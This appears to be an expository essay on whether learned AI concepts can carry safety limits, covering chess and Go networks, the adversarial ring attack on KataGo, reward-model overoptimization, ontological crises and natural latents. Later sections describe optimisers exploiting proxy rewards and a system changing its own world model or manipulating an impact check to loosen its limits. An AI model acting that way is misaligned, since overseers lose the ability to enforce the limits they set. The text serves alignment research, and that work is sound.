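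These results show that a model can learn a new word from examples and that a word can change a model's behaviour about as well as the examples did. People taught the models these words, mostly for concepts that people already have. The closest to a machine concept was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model gives a higher probability. To support the argument about understanding, an experiment would have to teach people a word for a concept found in a machine, and the follow-up has no such experiment.

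In the test that compares words with descriptions, a word and its description could also both pass while applying to different answers, and this weakness affects any attempt to agree on a concept. For the word that means a wrong answer, Gemma's description listed truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. The description closed 127% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself, but the training answers were meant to be incorrect, not unreadable. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how wrong it was, and a garbled answer can score at least as high on that scale as a clear false one.

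## Concepts that are represented but go unused or fail under attack

Even when a network contains a human concept, the forestry company still has to ask whether the concept governs what the system does and whether it covers the cases people have in mind. Researchers can test both unusually directly in game-playing programs, because they can interfere with the network in the middle of a decision and use the rules of the game to determine which move was right.

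### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network represents future moves, as a human player usually does when giving up a knight. They switched off the search, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single pass through the network's 15 layers. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

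In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. No piece lands on h4 on the first move, but if the network picks the knight move because of the mate, its activations for h4 should affect the choice. The researchers tested this by activation patching, which Huang and Chang had used on counting networks. They changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing one piece, so that the network preferred a different move. Then they copied one square's activations at one layer from the changed position into the original and measured how much the probability of the right move fell.

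They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker version of the network, because such changes are more likely to act through calculation. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the changed square and the square of the first move, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

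Jenner and colleagues also found one route this information takes through the network. A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In one head, they zeroed only the weight that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, far more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

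A probe could also read the third move with 92% accuracy, but only the interventions show that the network's choice depends on that information. The result covers only the 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and the weaker version did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

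Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect to the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. He also studied positions with two moves of about equal strength. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two. Probes could read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on the network's choice. Cruz thinks the network may use the replies in some indirect way that patching misses, and he can't say whether it plans or matches elaborate patterns.

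### When later layers override the answer

A concept can affect a network's decision without determining it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles in which Leela's network represents the winning line but plays a different move. It uses a logit lens, which converts a chosen layer's representation directly into move probabilities, skipping all later layers. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. In 97% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose.

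Look-ahead worked in much the same way in these puzzles as in the solved ones. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. In one mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing the single attention weight lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The information about the mate was therefore raising the move's probability, but only to 5.8%.

To find out what outweighed it, the researchers measured which human concepts each layer's move choices favour. For a concept c, such as Stockfish 8's king safety term, they computed

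Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(after move m) − c(before)],

where p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Suppose a sacrifice lowers one's own king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 30% has a Δc of −12 + 7 = −5, and one that gives it only 10% has −4 + 9 = 5. In Leela, late layers increasingly favoured safe play over attack.

The researchers then steered the network against this tendency by reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. In the separate set of 8,648, steering recovered 71.7%. They conclude that learned habits of cautious play override the computed solution.

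The steering result suggests that caution plays a role but probably overstates how much. The same steering also let the network solve 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover existing answers. Winning moves in puzzles are often bold, so anything that makes the network bolder should raise its score. The researchers also ran causal tests on only one network and don't know how it implements the caution.

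These puzzles probably never came up in Leela's training, and cautious play that works in ordinary games carried over to positions where it fails. The training objective does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its tries on the right move, so training would have rewarded that move.

For the forestry company, this means patching could show that a concept such as "grove" affects the system's felling even though the limit is still unsafe. The limit has to hold whenever it applies, but the system's tendency to maximise timber might outweigh the concept in a few unusual groves.

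### The ring attack on KataGo

Most tests so far use positions that people happened to collect. Researchers can test where a concept holds more severely by searching for positions where it fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such a search for networks trained on lists of chess moves. In one version, the attacker plays the legal move that makes a probe misread the board most. If the network relies on the board that the probe reads, these misreadings should also lead it to make illegal moves.

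The best-known attack of this kind is on Go programs. Players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, or "alive", because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will live.

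Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by AlphaZero's method. They trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and it could only make legal moves. The first attacker exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

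| KataGo's search (tries per move) | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, at 4,096 tries per move, is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million tries take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so it does not win through general skill at Go.

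The second attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a large ring of KataGo's own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo has time to save the ring but plays elsewhere, because for most of the game its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

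Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, and a player that weak should win almost none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs.

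### Which judgement fails

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its neighbours. It could count a group's liberties by keeping a running total that each stone receives from one side, increases by the number of liberties next to it, and passes to the other side.

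Adding up liberties from stone to stone gives the right count on a chain with two ends. If the chain has 3 liberties, each next to a different stone, the count at a middle stone is the total from each end plus that stone's own liberties, which comes to 3. If the ends are joined to make a ring, the total arriving from each side already includes all 3 liberties, so the count at that stone is 6 after one lap and 12 after two. The network then treats a ring that is close to capture as a group with many liberties.

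Wu's evidence is that the error goes away when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25, and a few differed sharply in layer 26. This fits a count that goes wrong on rings but does not establish that the network counts this way. Wu said he was over 70% confident in the broad explanation. He estimated that large vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a simple count would almost always be right and training would do little to replace it.

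### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 tries per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others.

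| Program | New attacker | Program's tries per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Rings with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
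| New program built on a transformer | Crowded rings | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so their win rates can't be used to rank the defences. More search helps KataGo resist attack. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 tries, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. Each new KataGo soon beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 tries. After nine rounds, the last attacker still found a ring that worked, using 26% as much computation as was spent on KataGo.

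The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether convolution caused the weakness. A transformer can pass information directly between distant points, so it doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play to about the level of top professionals, and it lost to the same kind of attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used 24 openings from the attack to test a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable. Wu's explanation therefore can't rest on convolution alone. A transformer might still learn a count that fails on rings, since rings are just as rare in its training games.

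In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture one in return, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The network's input marks the moves this rule currently forbids, so its designers gave it the concept directly, but it still failed to anticipate when the rule would apply.

### A missing concept or one with gaps

Tseng and colleagues write that strong Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. According to Wu, KataGo has a concept of liberties very close to the human one, but it gives the wrong answer in a rare class of positions. One participant in the forum discussion took this mismatch on such a simple concept as evidence against a strict form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which any capable learner should arrive at exactly the same concept. Another replied that the model had almost learned the natural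 concept and that methods for making networks more robust would probably bring it closer.

The two descriptions predict different things about repair. If KataGo has the human concept with a few gaps, examples of some rings should teach it about rings in general. If it uses a different rule, each kind of ring may need its own correction. The evidence favours the second prediction, because the retrained networks handled the rings they had seen but failed on rings that looked barely different to people. In a comment collected in *All of polytope's Comments + Replies* (polytope is his user name), Wu points out that the number of different ring fights is combinatorially large, so it matters little which one a given attacker finds. Still, the defences made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Nobody has yet located the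 counting rule inside the network.

A limit placed on a network can fail under either description. Suppose someone barred KataGo from giving up a large living group, and relied on the network's own evaluation of which groups are alive. The limit would work in nearly every ordinary game. In the attack, KataGo would leave the ring undefended without breaking the limit as the network applies it, because the network still treats the ring as alive and in no danger.

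### When a learned concept becomes a target

The Go attacker was built to find errors, but an optimiser can also find them by accident when it maximises a learned concept. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use their scores to train language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. Then they optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold reward.

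In one method, best-of-n sampling, they drew n answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. In the other they used reinforcement learning. The curves that fitted the gold reward were

- best-of-n sampling: d · (α − β·d),
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The gold reward rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

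With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Halving β moves the peak to 2.5 at d = 5 and the return to zero to d = 10. The larger proxies in the experiment behaved more like the second case, with higher and later peaks, so greater size delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The experiment is small by 2026 standards, and the gold model was itself a network, so the results don't measure how fast a proxy's scores diverge from real people's judgments.

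A learned concept can agree with human judgement on average and still fail under optimisation. Suppose the forestry company's system draws felling plans at random, rejects those that its learned concept of lasting harm flags, and carries out whichever of the rest yields the most timber. The concept agrees with a forester on 999 plans in 1,000. The other plan clears a whole grove and yields more timber than any acceptable plan, but the concept does not flag it. The system will choose such a plan whenever it draws one, and the probability of drawing at least one in n plans is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

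| Plans drawn | Grove cleared, 99.9% agreement | Grove cleared, 99.99% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If one concept has a tenth as many errors as another, a system using it can consider only ten times as many plans before the risk is the same. An average score would barely distinguish the two concepts.

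An optimiser that learns where to look needs far fewer tries than random sampling. The KataGo attacker learned to win nearly every game using a shape that appears in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another attacker may do better. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against a version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of defence. The new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 tries per move, but only 4% at 4,096. A tester who stopped there might have judged KataGo safe with enough search, but the attacker from the ninth round beat the same version in 42% of games at 65,536 tries.

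## Carrying a goal's limit into a richer world model

Even a concept without gaps can stop working as a limit if the system's next world model no longer contains the states that people wrote the limit for. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). People can write a goal by hand only for a model they understand, by giving each of its states a value. So they might write the goal for a simple model and let the system improve the model later. But the goal then has no values for the new states, and the system can't compare plans until it has translated the goal into the new model.

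His example is a system that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a given temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the goal may refer to nothing in the new model.

One way around this is to define the goal in terms of the system's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever world model the system uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for it. For example, a forestry system whose goal mentioned only a tree counter's reading could meet it by tampering with the counter.

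### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc works with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the system takes an action, and the model moves to another state with probabilities given by a table T for that action. The new state then produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a table A.

He leaves the goal as it is and builds a map φ from the new model's states back to the old ones. For each new state s, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state o. The value of the new state is then

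U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o).

The map should depend only on how the two models work, whatever names their states have, and if the models are nearly identical it should pair up their states almost exactly. To find it, de Blanc adds a second map ψ in the other direction and uses each model to simulate the other. Starting from a new state, φ gives the matching old states, the old model predicts the result of an action, and ψ translates that result back. The outcome should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and matched states should produce similar readings. The best maps minimise

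Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The sum runs over the actions, 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P·log(P/Q), over the columns of two tables. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description. His printed formula gives them an extra factor that doesn't fit the sizes of the tables.)

He tried this on a corridor. The system first believes that the corridor has four locations and later learns that it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. A simple search found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

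| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old right end corresponds to the new right end, so the translated goal is to stand there, as most people would expect.

A limit on a middle location translates less cleanly. Suppose the goal barred the system from old location 3. In a corridor of four, that is the third from the left and the second from the right. In a corridor of five, those are two different places, 3 and 4. Under the map, entering new location 4 counts as a full violation and entering new location 3 as about half of one. The map treats new location 4 as the closer match because, like old location 3, it is one step from the right-hand wall. The person who set the limit may have barred the place for some other reason.

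De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models of this kind, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones.

### Ten trees under two maps

The forestry company faces the corridor problem with higher stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company works in plots of eleven spruces and that its old model distinguishes two outcomes, "within the limit" (at most ten trees felled) and "over the limit". The new model also distinguishes trunks from organisms, and it includes a small aspen grove whose eleven stems share one root system. Two candidate maps give the probability that each new state corresponds to "over the limit".

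| Outcome in the new model | Trunk map | Organism map |
|---|---|---|
| Ten spruces felled | 1% | 1% |
| Eleven spruces felled | 99% | 99% |
| All eleven aspen stems felled | 99% | 1% |

If the system may take any action that has at most a 5% chance of breaking the limit, it must leave the grove alone under the trunk map but may clear it under the organism map.

Suppose the company has 1,000 records of felled spruce plots, each correctly marked "within" or "over". Both maps give these records the same probability, 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the records don't change the odds between the maps, and a million more like them wouldn't either. But a single record of a cleared grove, marked "over" by a forester, would multiply the odds in favour of the trunk map by 99.

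De Blanc's procedure compares what the two models predict in every state, including the grove, so it can choose between the maps without such records. However, its choice depends on the sensors. Suppose the system's only sensor is a camera at the log pile that detects whether there are more than ten logs and is right 99% of the time. For the cleared grove, the new model predicts a reading of "more than ten". The mismatch with the old model's prediction is about 0.004 bits under the trunk map and 5.5 bits under the organism map, so the procedure chooses the trunk map.

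A different camera could photograph the plot the following summer and report whether anything is growing. In a spruce plot, something grows if the system felled ten trees and nothing does if it felled all eleven. In the grove, the roots send up new shoots after the felling, so the photograph looks like one of a plot where the system kept to the limit. The two maps' scores swap, and the organism map now does better. With both cameras, the maps tie on this part of the score, and an even split between them does very slightly better than either.

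An even split can defeat the limit, because de Blanc's formula averages the values of the old states. If the penalty for going over the limit is 20 units and the timber in the grove is worth 11, the system counts only half the penalty, which is 10, and clears the grove. The translation has turned the company's limit into a penalty that the value of the timber can outweigh.

### Natural latents

There would be fewer ways to carry a goal's limit into a richer world model if the world itself favoured certain ways of dividing it up, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims. John Wentworth proposed the hypothesis, and in his version the concepts that a wide variety of learners will share are simple summaries of the information needed to predict other things. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to goals, since the things people value are variables in their own world models, such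 as trees, and not the state of every particle in the universe. A system can respect a limit on trees only if something in its own model corresponds to trees.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that such a correspondence must exist under two conditions. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the connection between them with quite different hidden variables, called latents.

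- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Suppose two photographs show the same tree and the weather on different days, and the weather on one day is unrelated to the weather on the other. The tree's species is a natural latent, because either photograph reveals it and nothing else connects the photographs. The species combined with the first day's weather also satisfies mediation, but the second photograph doesn't reveal the first day's weather. If Alice uses this combined latent and Bob uses only the species, nobody can recover Alice's latent from Bob's.

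The main theorem is that if Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Suppose Bob's latent has the value b, and let p be the probability, given b, that Alice's latent has some value a. By redundancy, Alice's latent can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so each calculation gives a with probability p. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, so both calculations give a with probability p². Since the two calculations always agree, this probability is also p. Hence p = p², so p is 0 or 1 for every a, and b determines Alice's latent.

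If Alice's latent also satisfies mediation, it must satisfy redundancy for this guarantee to hold whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore follow from either observation alone, which is what redundancy requires.

Both conditions usually hold only approximately. If mediation is off by ε_med bits, and one observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about it. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, so on average either batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the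 majority in the other. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0, and the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

Temperature is their standard physical example. Separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium give nearly the same temperature estimate, and once the temperature is known, their detailed states are nearly independent. This description doesn't specify what the gas is made of, so De Blanc's temperature goal could survive the move to quantum physics if it defined temperature as what measurements of different chunks have in common, and if both models made the same predictions about those measurements.

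### What the theorem gives the forestry company

The company needs only its own concept to satisfy redundancy and the successor's latents to satisfy mediation. Suppose a drone photographs a plot on two different days, and either photograph is enough to count the trunks. If a successor makes the same predictions about the photographs, and its latents explain all the statistical dependence between them, then those latents determine the number of trunks. A comment under the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that this would let people read a quantity they care about from the system's latents without making the observations themselves. The company could then check a planned felling before the system carried it out.

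The same comment adds that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. Neither photograph shows whether the landowner agreed to the felling, so the theorem gives no assurance about a limit that mentions consent.

Even for trunks, the theorem shows only that the latents determine the number, which could be arbitrarily hard to calculate from them. Bob may use the raw photograph as his latent, which determines the number of trunks in the sense that somebody can count them. The probes and maps discussed earlier are tools for finding the calculation inside a real network.

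The theorem also doesn't determine whether a tree is a trunk or an organism. Genetic samples from two stems of one grove both reveal the same genotype, and the errors in the two samples are independent, so the genotype is a natural latent over the samples. A successor that explains both the photographs and the samples will have both concepts. Wentworth and Lorell say that learners who want to communicate still have to do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents", and over which parts of the world. For "ten trees", most of the problem is working out whether "trees" refers to trunks or organisms.

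### When the successor makes different predictions

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about the observations, but a company usually replaces a system to get better predictions. Let X₁ be the number of trunks in a plot, counted from a photograph, and X₂ the number of organisms, from a genetic survey. The old model covers only plantations and predicts that the two numbers are always equal. In that model, "the number of trees" is an exact natural latent, since either number determines it and nothing else connects them. A successor that includes aspen predicts that some plots have 40 trunks and one organism. Neither number now determines the other, and "the number of trees" no longer satisfies redundancy.

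The change would barely affect the errors in the approximate version of the theorem, because those errors are averages. Suppose one plot in 1,000 is a grove with a single organism, no other plot has only one organism, and a grove is equally likely to have any number of trunks from 1 to 64. The genetic survey leaves log₂ 64 = 6 bits of uncertainty about the number of trunks in a grove and none elsewhere. The average over all plots is 0.006 bits, about a tenth of the error in the coin example. The old concept would look almost perfectly natural even though it would be useless in every grove.

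Two learners can also have very different natural latents even when their predictions seem close, as Wentworth and Lorell had shown in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In their example, a channel carries a million-bit message. One learner is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small compared with the two million bits of input and output. Yet the whole message is a natural latent for the first learner and an empty latent is one for the second, both to within about a billionth of a bit, so the two latents differ by a million bits.

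Several comments under the post question whether this is a defect of the theory. One argues that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change concepts a great deal. For example, a short paper on an experiment that settles which of two theories of the brain is right can change how researchers divide up the whole subject. Another comment doubts that learners with similar training data would ever differ in this way. That may be true of two systems that the company trains side by side, but it is less reassuring about a successor that has learned one surprising fact, such as that the stems of a grove are one plant.

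One partial repair is to build the latent by resampling each observation from its probabilities given the others. In the channel example, the learners then still disagree about which values the latent takes, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. This works in general, though the post calls the bound "mediocre" because it grows with the number of observations. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays natural under a weighted average of several models' predictions as the weights change, it is approximately natural under each model. The company could test a concept by mixing its old and new models in different proportions, but it would have to test groves separately, or the average would again hide them.

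A full result for nearly equal predictions would be valuable. As a comment under *Natural Latents* points out, even a superhuman system would then need approximate counterparts of human concepts in any domain where it predicted only slightly better than people. A reply agrees but says that the theorems aren't always robust in this respect. One version that is robust uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis. The forum version also withdraws a claimed proof that a looser, random kind of natural latent always implies the exact kind. The proof had a fatal flaw, so the question is open. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers work on the whole research programme.

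### Whether the concepts come from the world or the learner

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because they resemble one another. Its main example is a thought experiment with a grid of 36 black or white pixels. System A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner square. If both have to use short programs, A will probably have a concept of the top half and B a concept of the inner square, and neither needs the other's. A system free to use a long program needs no such concepts, because it can list what to do for each pixel. The post concludes that learners must have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals before they converge, which largely undermines the claim that a "wide variety"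 of learners will do so.

A reply defending the hypothesis accepts only that convergence requires similar surroundings. It argues that different senses delay convergence, but that capable learners overcome the difference, as people did when they learned to use infrared light and radio. It argues that different goals shouldn't matter either once a system is capable across many tasks, because reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use a limited set of concepts. According to the reply, the hypothesis would be in doubt if capable, general systems with different pressures or goals didn't converge. The pixel systems are neither general nor very capable, so they don't test this. A forestry company's successor might, but nobody has run such a test on systems that differ widely in their goals and were trained without human data.

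Another reply is to put systems A and B on the same board. Each then has to predict what the other will do, so A has a reason to learn about the inner square. For the same reason, a forestry system that works among people would probably keep the foresters' concept of a tree, whether or not it needed that concept to fell trees.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position in between. It predicts that concepts will converge when learners face similar pressures and data, and diverge when an underlying condition changes. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but this shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, solve the problem differently. The post's example from machine learning is adversarial images, where a classifier that recognises ordinary apples classifies an altered one as a toaster. Fort and colleagues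 instead gave a classifier several resolutions of the same picture and required a consistent answer across them. To fool it, an attacker had to make changes that people understand, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that its white looks like snow on a mountain. The different design produced a more human concept from much the same kind of data.

Both hypotheses predict that the company's old and new systems will agree about ordinary spruces. Their predictions differ when the company changes the design, or when the system searches hard for plans that its concept of a tree allows. One commenter doubts that the hypotheses differ clearly, because the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, act on nearly every learner. Another thinks that natural concepts require a natural set of dimensions, since colours that form a tight cluster in one coordinate system often don't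 in another. The first commenter answers that definitions based on information don't depend on coordinates. That is correct for natural latents, but natural latents do depend on which observations one compares. With aspens, that choice determines whether the concept refers to trunks or organisms.

Physics gives another reason to doubt that one set of concepts will work at every level of detail. "No ray of light may enter this room" is a clear limit if light travels in straight rays. In the more accurate wave theory, light spreads around the edges of any opening, and there may be no exact fact about which rays entered. A successor that applied the limit strictly might never be able to open a door. To apply it more loosely, it would need someone to say how much light is acceptable.

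### Limits that splinter

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review a broader kind of limit, under which a system must complete its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Such a limit needs a default world to compare against, a measure of difference from it, and a world model that predicts what an action will do. Most of the proposals they review concern the first two. They found little work on what happens to the limit when the world model changes, and consider this problem as important as the others.

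Naiff and Goel describe the danger in terms of "model splintering", the subject of a series of posts Stuart Armstrong published from 2020. A concept splinters when the system refines its model and the concept no longer picks out one clear thing. Naiff and Goel want "low impact" to stay intact or, if it splinters, to be replaced by a version that still tracks what people care about. They point out that people's concepts splinter too. Someone who loses their religious faith, for example, may stop seeing private blasphemy as a grave act with large consequences.

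A refined model does not itself show which differences matter. Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument against measuring impact by physical size. If a system's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, the planets' orbits may shift noticeably within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead listing billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and requiring the system to leave them near the values they would have had without it. This works only while the entries keep their meaning, so an entry such as "the number of trees in Utah" would have the same problem as the aspens.

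Naiff and Goel also warn that a system may have a reason to change its own model. If the model determines what counts as impact, the system gains freedom from a model that makes its impact look small. The forestry system, for example, is allowed to cut far more timber if its model counts organisms instead of trunks. Even if no one intends it, training that rewards timber will favour whichever way of counting lets the system cut more, unless something else in the training keeps the counting method fixed.

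### Four ways to carry the limit across

The company has at least four options, which rest on different assumptions and treat the grove of eleven stems differently.

| Response | What it assumes | The grove |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model as the judge | The old model can assess the new system's plans, and the plans don't exploit its gaps | Forbidden, because the old model counts trunks |
| Translate by the best map | The score that ranks the maps tracks what people meant | Depends on the sensors |
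| Act only where all plausible maps agree | The right map is among them, and holding back is safe | Forbidden |
| Ask people when the maps diverge | The system notices the divergence, and people can judge the case | Waits for an answer |

Naiff and Goel suggest a version of the first, in which a developer would train a separate classifier on people's ratings of how large an action's impact was and leave the world model unchanged, so that no update could splinter the concept. They add that a system might learn to manipulate this check. A company that wants a better world model would have to keep the old one running beside it and have the new system present its plans in a form the old model accepts, such as predicted photographs.

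The old model also can't detect harm that it has no states for. Suppose the successor's world model includes a herbicide that spreads through shared roots. The successor treats ten aspen stems with it, and the whole grove dies. The old model counts only ten trees, so the plan appears to stay within the limit. A search for the best plan can find such gaps, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Translating the goal with the best map uses the new model's information, so its prediction that the whole grove will die can affect the verdict. De Blanc suggests that programmers write the goal in terms of one model they understand and translate it into every model in a given family before switching the system on, which would let people examine the translations first. This works only if the family contains the model that the system eventually learns. Where the old data don't determine the translation, the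 scoring rule does, and in the example its result depended on the choice of camera.

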